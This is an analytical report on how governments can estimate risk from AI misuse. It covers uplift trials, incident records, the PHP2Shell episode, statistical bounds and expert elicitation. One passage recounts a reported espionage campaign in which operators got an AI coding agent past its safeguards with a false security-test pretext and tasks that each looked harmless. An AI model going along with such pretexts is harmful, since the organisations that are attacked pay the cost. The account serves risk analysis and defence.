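A government has to decide whether the percentage-point increase or the ratio applies to real attackers. Suppose one novice in 1,000 would succeed without AI, because a real attack is much harder than the trial. Adding 7 percentage points would mean 70 more successes per 1,000, while multiplying by 2.62 would mean fewer than two more. The ratio seems more likely to carry over to a harder task, but nobody has shown that it does. Even doubling p, from 1.5% to 3%, would justify the backup equipment in the earlier electricity grid example.

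A bigger trial would narrow the range. The researchers calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 425 people in each group, each spending weeks in a laboratory, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

### Why a virology test pointed the other way

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. Zhang and colleagues recount that in 2025 a leading AI model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions in their own specialities. That result alone would probably lead readers to expect novices with AI to do very well in a laboratory.

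The test compares a model with an expert, while the laboratory trial compares novices who have a model with novices who don't. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts are relevant or recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, the models often gave wrong details for one of the core tasks. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

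Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, but AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither pattern is strong evidence of whether using AI more affects success, since people who are keen or stuck may ask more questions.

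A trial can also miss real help when success requires several steps. If AI raised the chance of success on each of three independent tasks from 40% to 45%, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4% to 9.1%. Success would be 1.4 times as likely, but the gain of 2.7 percentage points is far too small for a trial of 153 people to detect.

Tests of a model on its own can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person can question several models for hours and check their answers against one another, which a one-question test misses. In their study, though, the models alone often beat the novices who were using them. The novices evidently weren't using the models as well as they could have, and people may well get better at this with practice.

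### Trials of cyberattacks

AI should help more with attacks on computers, because the whole task happens on a screen, but the first large trial found little effect. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 157 people, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute and run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The trial included three complete attacks, and almost nobody finished the two harder ones with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills, but most of the estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant.

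AI helped the novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" because AI gave the novices some basic skills and perhaps a reason to keep going. The completion rates may understate the importance of this early help if it keeps people involved who would otherwise have given up.

A trial published in November 2026 found a much larger effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired testers with similar experience and gave one in each pair a coding agent running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After eight hours on the same practice network, the testers with AI scored 66 on average, compared with 27 for those without. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI broke into the internal network, compared with three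 of the 20 without it. That is a difference of 50 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 20 to 70, so a small trial can be enough to detect an effect when it is large.

The same AI working alone scored 76, more than the average tester with AI, but never got into the internal network. A government that had tested only the AI would have missed what people could do with it. Testers with AI also made 505 attempts on targets they had no permission to attack, compared with eight by testers without AI. A real attacker wouldn't care about permission, but might worry that the extra attempts would make getting caught more likely.

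It is hard to say why the two cyber trials had such different results. The second had more experienced people, a newer model and an agent that could carry out commands itself. Yu and colleagues also chose a model that rarely refused this kind of work, whereas half of the people with AI in the British trial met refusals. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and each suggests a different policy. If refusals explain it, for example, safeguards are very valuable.

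### What the trials leave out

The models in a trial are out of date by the time its results are published. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By December 2026, even the newest model in it was more than 15 months old. Researchers can't simply rerun a trial on each new model, as they can with a capability test, because they have to recruit new people each time. A model can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing requests it had accepted when the team designed the experiment.

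A proxy also omits parts of a real attack. The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Nobody carried out the plans in Amazon's trial, so experts had to guess whether they would work. These omissions could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether AI is better or worse at the missing parts. A null result on one route to an attack is also not evidence about the other routes.

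Most trials measure only how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls this "efficacy uplift" and distinguishes it from "volume uplift", where AI lets attackers launch more attacks, and "target uplift", where it lets them attack bigger or better-defended victims. A trial that gives everyone one task and a fixed amount of time can't detect volume uplift, although extra attempts alone can greatly raise the danger, as in the earlier water-company example.

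Researchers can't recruit terrorists for these trials, so they use students and other volunteers, who have less at stake. A trained team might gain more from the model than a novice would, because it can spot the model's mistakes, or it might gain less, because it already knows most of what the model could tell it.

Averages also hide the rare people who matter most. Suppose AI makes no difference to 199 people in 200 but guarantees success for the other one, who would certainly have failed without it. A trial that gave AI to 77 people would have a 68% chance of including no such person among them, yet there would be about five among 1,000 would-be attackers. Talent also matters without AI. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the highest score was 158 without AI and 135 with it.

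### How alarmed and sceptical readers use the same results

When RAND published its trial in 2024, DailyAI found it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan. The same article quoted Mouton's warning that later models might close the gap. Both reactions were fair, but the trial had not measured what later models could do.

Readers also disagree about the computer-based biology trial. Worried readers cite the fourfold gain in accuracy. A sceptical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, replies that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so even with AI the novices got most answers wrong. This objection is strong if an attacker must get nearly everything right the first time, but weak if he can check his answers and try again.

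The laboratory trial is the sceptics' best evidence because it comes closest to the real work and its main result was null. People who are more worried respond that the models are old, that participants with AI got further on almost every step, and that the trial couldn't rule out a doubling. The sceptics seem right that AI in mid-2025 did not turn large numbers of novices into competent laboratory workers. The evidence supports them much less on newer models or more skilled users, and the penetration-testing trial is a reason not to assume that one null result will hold for either.

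Trials in biology don't yet give governments a numerical threshold they could put into law. Anterola and colleagues, who proposed a way to calculate the harm from AI misuse, found the biological evidence too thin to support one. More trials would help, but people may still interpret each one to suit themselves. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggests recording, before a trial starts, what people think its possible results would imply about the real world. If sceptics and alarmed readers had agreed beforehand that a 10-point uplift would be worrying and a 2-point uplift reassuring, both would find it harder to dismiss the result.

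## What recorded attacks and incidents show

Trials use volunteers rather than real attackers, so governments also need to know what criminals, spies and terrorists have done with AI. Records of past incidents help governments estimate both the probability of an attack (p) and the loss it would cause (L). But these records leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and they include AI's role in an attack only if somebody recognised it and made it public.

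### Who keeps the records

National cyber agencies keep records of attacks, mostly those that victims noticed and chose to report. Their investigators can often examine the victims' computers, which gives them excellent evidence. But the agencies keep many details secret to protect victims and sources, and they usually can't tell whether AI was involved, because a phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

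An AI company can see what attackers type into its own products, but not what people do with rival products or with open-weight models on their own computers, and it chooses which cases to publish. Security companies investigate break-ins for their customers and publish reports too. In November 2026, for example, Google reported that intruders had used an AI hacking tool against the US aerospace sector, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (2026). Security companies know a great deal about attacks, but they also sell protection against them.

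Incident databases rely mostly on news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites one of them, the AI Incident Database, which listed 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Some of that growth may reflect more harm, but more people were also using AI, and more journalists were writing about it.

Court records take longer to appear but are more reliable, because lawyers for the other side can challenge the evidence. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. An English court heard that a chatbot companion had encouraged him, but it didn't sentence him until October 2023. Court records also cover only the attackers whom the police catch.

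Secrecy and poor detection keep incidents out of the record, while commercial and journalistic interest makes the recorded cases more dramatic than the missing ones.

### Three years of British figures

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes a count of its cases every year. *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) gives the latest count, for September 2025 to August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported the previous year's count, and TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns* gives the earliest.

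| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled in 2025, then fell by 61% in 2026. If incidents happened independently and at a steady rate, chance would usually move a count of 80 by no more than about 18 either way, so something else must have changed. A single flaw in a popular product can produce dozens of victims at once, or officials may have graded incidents differently. Extrapolating the 2025 increase would have given a forecast of about 470 incidents for 2026, nearly six times the actual number.

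That fall came in a year when AI models were getting much better at hacking tests. So far, AI has not produced an obvious surge in serious British incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that people are finding software flaws much faster, but experts have not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that use them. The NCSC nevertheless expects such a rise.

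At large organisations, 88% of incidents started in one of four familiar ways: exploiting an internet-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote-access service. NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026) reports that phishing and password theft were the most common type among the 1,164 incidents the agency handled in the first quarter of 2026.

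The 88% figure describes how attackers got in, so it doesn't show that AI hardly matters yet. An attacker can use AI to write a phishing message or find a flaw in an application, and the incident will still count as one of the same four methods. The figure is much better evidence about defence, because installing software updates promptly and requiring a second login check help against these methods whether or not the attacker has AI.

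The records also help analysts estimate L. Jaguar Land Rover, a carmaker, put the direct cost of the 2025 attack on it at about £196 million, and Constantin reports that the NCSC linked the attack to growth of only 0.1% in the British economy in the third quarter of that year. An analyst can use the direct cost to estimate L for an AI-assisted attack on a similar factory, because a stopped production line costs the same whether or not the attackers used AI.

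### Documented attacks with AI

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviews how attackers use AI and gives two recent examples. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly got into devices using passwords stolen in earlier incidents, because the devices had weak passwords and no second login check. In June, an attacker used AI to build a malware laboratory, where several AI agents looked up new attack techniques in security research, tried them against different security products and reported which ones escaped detection.

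In the February case, AI helped an unskilled person use old techniques on a large scale, which fits the British figures. The June case is more worrying because the agents were doing development work that normally requires skilled people.

GAO took both examples from industry reporting. A minister who reads a company's blog post about the February attack, then GAO's assessment, then an academic paper that cites GAO, has still seen only one piece of evidence. Several of the experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key problem, so officials may find it hard to check such cases themselves.

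The best-known case was also reported by a company. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that it believed, with high confidence, worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The operators told the model it was doing a legitimate test for a security company, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

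Security researchers raised several doubts:

- Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could have used to check the account or search their own networks.
- It named no victims and gave little evidence for blaming China.
- It didn't explain how it had measured the 80–90%.
- It first wrote that the model had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.
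- It concluded that defenders should use AI as well, and it sells AI.

Some critics also doubted that attackers could get so much out of a model when honest security testers often found it frustrating. Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery.

The doubt about capability now looks weak, because within about six months a later Anthropic model had completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step practice attack in six of ten attempts. The doubts about evidence remain, because a model's ability to run such a campaign doesn't show that this one happened as Anthropic described it. But a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to announce that spies had manipulated its product into helping them. The case is reasonable evidence that largely automated espionage is possible. It doesn't show how common such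 espionage is, because nobody knows how many similar campaigns went unnoticed or used another company's model.

### What terrorists have done

The clearest evidence on terrorism concerns propaganda. In 2023 the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism reported that it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist channels. Supporters of Islamic State later produced news bulletins with AI-generated presenters.

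There is less evidence on attacks. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. The FBI called it an act of terrorism, and investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Earlier that year, police said the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel had used ChatGPT in his planning, though the FBI treated his death as a suicide with no links to terrorism.

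Neither case shows that AI made the attack possible. Both men might have found what they needed with a search engine, and a police file has no comparison group that could rule this out. Investigators may overestimate AI's importance because chatbots keep written logs, while a conversation with a knowledgeable friend usually leaves no record. The public may also underestimate it, because police have good reasons not to publish details of plots they stop.

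In October 2026, Casper and colleagues still described the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a future event. GAO's undercover testers got workable attack plans from widely used AI services, as reported in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), but the tests don't show whether terrorists are doing the same.

### The wave of election fakes

In early 2024, many people expected AI-made deception to disrupt the elections due in dozens of countries. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. These fears seemed justified in January, when an American political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a recorded call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

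The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 UK general election, and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that these changed any result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

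In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed cases that WIRED magazine had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some candidates, for instance, had used AI to translate their own speeches. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that similar content could usually have been made cheaply without AI, for example by hiring an impersonator or putting a false caption on an old video. Contrary to what forecasts had assumed, a lack of good tools was mostly not holding liars back.

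Researchers who count viral fakes are likely to miss those that circulate in private messages. They also can't easily measure whether voters have become more willing to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Even so, if there had been enough fakes to swing several national elections, researchers would probably have found more than 27 viral cases in Britain, France and the rest of the EU.

The 2024 record is also getting old. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a realistic fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won easily, so the fake evidently didn't decide the election, but it was a more dangerous kind of lie than most in 2024 because voters had little time to learn the truth.

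### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The second feared wave concerned PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. In 2024 security researchers found worrying bugs in it, but nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers didn't fix them. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, turned two of the bugs into an attack, called PHP2Shell, that could take over a web server.

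The PHP Foundation and the largest web hosts worked on the fixes in secret for about ten weeks. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), the secret then came out in stages. The flaws' reference numbers appeared on forums, Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack, and another company released software that already contained the fixes. The foundation published the fixes on 21 October.

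Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, days before the patches, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). The Next Web's *Millions of PHP2Shell attempts so far, but officials see no break-in* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline.

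Few reports of successful attacks followed. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attacks by 22 October, and the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said that the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, withdrew its suggestion that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. There was still no publicly reported victim on 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), although attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers. Two days later, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) listed 209,276 attempts on the company's sensors and two successes, both by one attacker against GreyNoise's decoys.

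Accounts of the episode still differ. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 4 November 2026) describes the exploit as "ravaging" servers, a much stronger description than the October counts support. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (3 December 2026) still left open whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

### Why prevention looks like a false alarm

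The quiet in October could mean that the PHP fixes arrived in time, or that the flaws were never as dangerous as people feared.

Suppose officials think a flaw is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A dangerous flaw leads to mass attacks 90% of the time if nobody fixes it and 10% of the time if everyone does, while a harmless one never leads to attacks. If nobody fixes the flaw and no attacks follow, the probability that it was dangerous drops from 50% to 9%. If everyone fixes it and no attacks follow, the probability drops only to 47%. Officials therefore learn almost nothing about the threat from a successful defence, and find it hard to refute a critic who calls it a false alarm.

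To judge a threat better, governments need to look at systems the defence didn't reach. Millions of servers stayed unpatched after 21 October, and the decoys were deliberately left unpatched. If patches were the main reason for the lack of attacks, attackers should have broken into many of the unpatched servers. There was no sign of this in the first week, which suggests that the difficulty of the attack mattered more than the patches.

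The comparison is imperfect. GreyNoise's figures work out to about one success per 100,000 attempts, but that isn't a competent attacker's success rate, since many of the requests may never have had a chance of working. A single good exploit could also work on many servers. The security company Trail of Bits told others that it had built an exploit that works on ordinary servers, and hasn't released it. And because the biggest hosts got fixes early, criminals may have seen less profit in building their own exploits. This Week in Security's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) credits both the coordinated fixes and luck, which seems about right.

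Installing a free update takes so little effort that it is worthwhile under either explanation. Taking a bank's services offline is far more disruptive, so only a higher probability of attack could justify it. The banks had to decide before anyone had the October counts.

### What quiet years prove

Nobody has recorded a largely automated attack that blacked out a country's power grid. How reassuring is that? Statisticians have a quick method, the rule of three. Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no events is the one for which:

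(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to:

p = 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper 95% bound on its probability, p, is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

For ten years without an attack, the rule gives 3/10, or 30% a year. The approximation is a little rough for so few years, and the exact figure is 26%. That record therefore can't rule out a threat that would strike about once every four years. If the 2% threshold for the grid equipment were annual, a government would need about 150 years without an attack to show from the record alone that the threat was below it.

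Officials could pool the records of similar countries. If thirty countries record no attacks over ten years, that gives 300 country-years and an upper bound of 1% on the annual chance of an attack in each country. But those countries share software and enemies, so their years without a recorded attack are not independent, and the true bound is higher. Poor detection also raises the bound, which doubles if investigators would recognise only half of the attacks.

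These problems are manageable, but the rule fails when the technology changes every year, because p is then different in each trial. If the probability of an attack doubles annually, ten quiet years are compatible with a probability of up to 86% in the tenth year and set no useful limit on the eleventh. The early years were quiet mainly because the attack was nearly impossible, so they provide almost no information about the present. If only models from the past year are good enough to run the attack, n is 1, however long the record, and the exact bound is 95%.

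An upper bound of 86% means only that a lack of recorded incidents can't rule the threat out. Quoting it as a forecast would misuse the method, and a probability that high would be absurd for most threats. The case against the threat has to rest on other evidence, such as tests, inspections or knowledge of what attackers want.

Governments can learn more about risk from failed attacks than from years without incidents. According to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), attackers whom Britain and the EU linked to Russia's FSB security service targeted Poland's energy grid in December 2025, and 500,000 people could have lost power if they had succeeded. A list of blackouts would omit that attack. Suppose instead that a country records every serious attempt and finds one every two years, and that its engineers think one attempt in ten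 would succeed. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then about 5%. If a new AI model makes success twice as likely, officials can raise the estimate to 10% without waiting for a blackout.

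## Asking experts for probabilities

New kinds of attack have few past incidents, so any estimate of their probability must rely partly on judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or other estimates from specialists and combining them. Nuclear engineers have long used it for failures so rare that there is no record of them. A government department does something similar, with less structure, when it assigns a percentage probability to an attack in its risk register.

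The process is structured because ordinary meetings distort judgement. If the most senior person in the room says 5%, few juniors will say 40%, and the minutes will show more agreement than there was.

### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, the experts don't need to meet. Each writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. The organiser sends everyone all the answers without names, and the experts can then revise their own. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. The organiser then reports the median or average of the final estimates.

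In an early exercise on a threat that had no precedent, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the narrower range was more accurate. People may move towards the group because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out, and we can't tell which from the final numbers.

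The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts talk to one another but has them make their estimates privately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI threats. Each expert studies the question and makes a first estimate alone. The group then discusses the estimates, while skilled forecasters press people to explain their reasoning. Each expert then makes a second estimate alone, and the organisers combine only these second estimates.

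For each quantity, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes makes people consider how they might be wrong. The confidence figure lets organisers compare ranges given at different confidence levels. For example, if an expert's best guess is 6%, with a range of 4% to 10% and 60% confidence, a common method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each extreme by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a 90% range of 3% to 12%.

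### Measuring whether experts are any good

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated analyst gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events, about 20 of them will happen. One attack can't show whether a forecast of 20% was right, so measuring calibration takes many forecasts.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

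The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose hackers break into one of ten companies. A forecaster who gave every company a 10% chance gets a Brier score of (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10, or 0.09, where lower is better. Giving every company 30% would score 0.13, and giving the hacked company 60% and each of the others 5% would score 0.02. The forecaster who said 10% every time was perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell the companies apart. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell likely targets from unlikely ones.

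The score is much less useful for rare events. If the true chance of an attack is 2%, a forecaster who keeps saying 0.2% will score only about 0.0003 worse, on average, than one who says 2%. Detecting a difference that small takes a very large number of forecasts, yet the gap between 0.2% and 2% could decide whether the government in the earlier example should buy its grid equipment.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have proved accurate. The organisers include "seed" questions, whose answers they know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. If an expert's ranges contain the truth for only three of ten seed questions, that expert gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do so badly only about once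 in 100,000 times. Narrow ranges earn extra weight, so experts can't score well by giving uselessly wide ones.

Cooke and his colleagues have found that weighting experts by their performance on seed questions usually works better than weighting them equally, but the seed questions must resemble the real ones. There have not been enough AI-run blackouts to provide such questions. Organisers could instead ask about trials whose results are not yet public, or how a forthcoming model will score on a hacking test. Someone who predicts these well may still be poor at judging whether terrorists will use the model. The AI studies described below all weighted their experts equally.

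### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published one of the first attempts to convert AI test scores into expected losses from cybercrime. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, including phishing by amateurs, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by a state. Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

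The work went as follows:

1. The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups what attackers do under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it.
2. They estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI, from incident data, case studies and expert advice.
3. They took tasks from two hacking tests and put them in order of difficulty. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them.
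4. They asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.
5. A computer combined the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible losses.

The simulation draws all the values in one round from the same expert, because a person who expects AI to produce more attackers may also expect it to make them more successful. Suppose one expert thinks AI will multiply the number of attackers by 1.2 and their chance of success by 1.2, with no change in damage. A second expert's figures are 3, 2 and 1.5. Multiplying each expert's figures gives 1.44 for the first and 9 for the second, an average of 5.2. Averaging each factor across the experts before multiplying would give only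 4.2, based on a combination of figures that neither expert expects.

The best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models, most of all in the model of amateur phishing. Expected losses fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies, but this may be due more to the method than to the attacks. The estimators thought clumsy AI tools could slow attackers down, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average.

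Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, 50 estimates in all, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight, SaferAI simulated experts by instructing copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

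SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the humans. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once the computer had multiplied everything, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. The other eight models' estimates could therefore be far too low, or the nine humans' could have been far too high. The comparison can't show which, because it only measures how closely the two groups agreed.

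The human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently having ignored that figure. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks. The experts also disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder, so their estimates were least useful for the more capable AI that governments most need to plan for.

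Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They concede that the models leave out how defenders would respond, assume that attackers can bypass every safeguard, and probably handle rare, enormous losses badly. The first two problems make the estimates too high and the third probably makes them too low, so a reader can't correct the total by adjusting it in one direction.

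### A forecast of biological risk

Forecasts that depend on a condition can be more useful to a government than a single probability, because they show in advance which developments should worry it. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028.

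In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test described earlier. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore thought these two measures could remove about two-thirds of the risk, so a government can use their forecasts to estimate both p and e in the rule for action.

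Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the virologists. OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, before the study was even published. The experts' numbers show how unlikely they had thought this was. The 0.3% had to allow for the possibility that AI would pass the test early. If q is the chance they gave to that, q × 1.5% can't be more than 0.3%, so q can't be more than about 20%. (The calculation is approximate because both figures are medians.)

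A later survey suggests that a government that raised its estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% would have gone higher than most specialists. After AI had matched the virologists, but before the results of the laboratory trial described earlier came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028 for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was still 0.3%, without the fivefold rise that the first panel had predicted, although the two surveys asked different people and the second also counted outbreaks that cost more than $1 trillion. Conditional forecasts show how experts think a result would change the risk, but experts may change their minds once the result arrives.

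### Ranking 24 risks

The largest recent panel used the Delphi method. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each covering only the areas they knew. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

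If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These were the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
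| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

With practical, cost-effective precautions, the chance for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. The severity scores are so close that the order of the five means little, but the panel's ranking is probably more useful for separating the top of the list from the bottom.

The 21% is hard to interpret because the threshold for money is much lower than the one for deaths. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An expert who expected AI to increase that by a fifth for one year could reasonably predict a catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. Another might have been thinking of an engineered plague. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different harms. It would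 therefore be a mistake to pair the 21% with a loss of a million lives, as it would be with the estimates from the 64 Australian experts.

It is also hard to infer the overall danger from these figures. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Under the experts' own figures, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely single risk, if the same few events caused all of them. The researchers warn against adding up the risks, because they didn't ask about the combined probability and expect the outcomes to be correlated.

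### How experts and forecasters have done so far

Few forecasts about AI threats can be checked yet, but several about AI's abilities can. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the median AI expert said 2030. It happened in July 2025. As with the virology test, both groups predicted too late a date, but here the AI experts were closer.

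Forecasters made the opposite error about the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

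The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists' main mistake was overestimating novices. They expected nearly five times as many people to succeed with the internet alone as actually did, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. The virologists were closer than the superforecasters on how much AI would help. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling.

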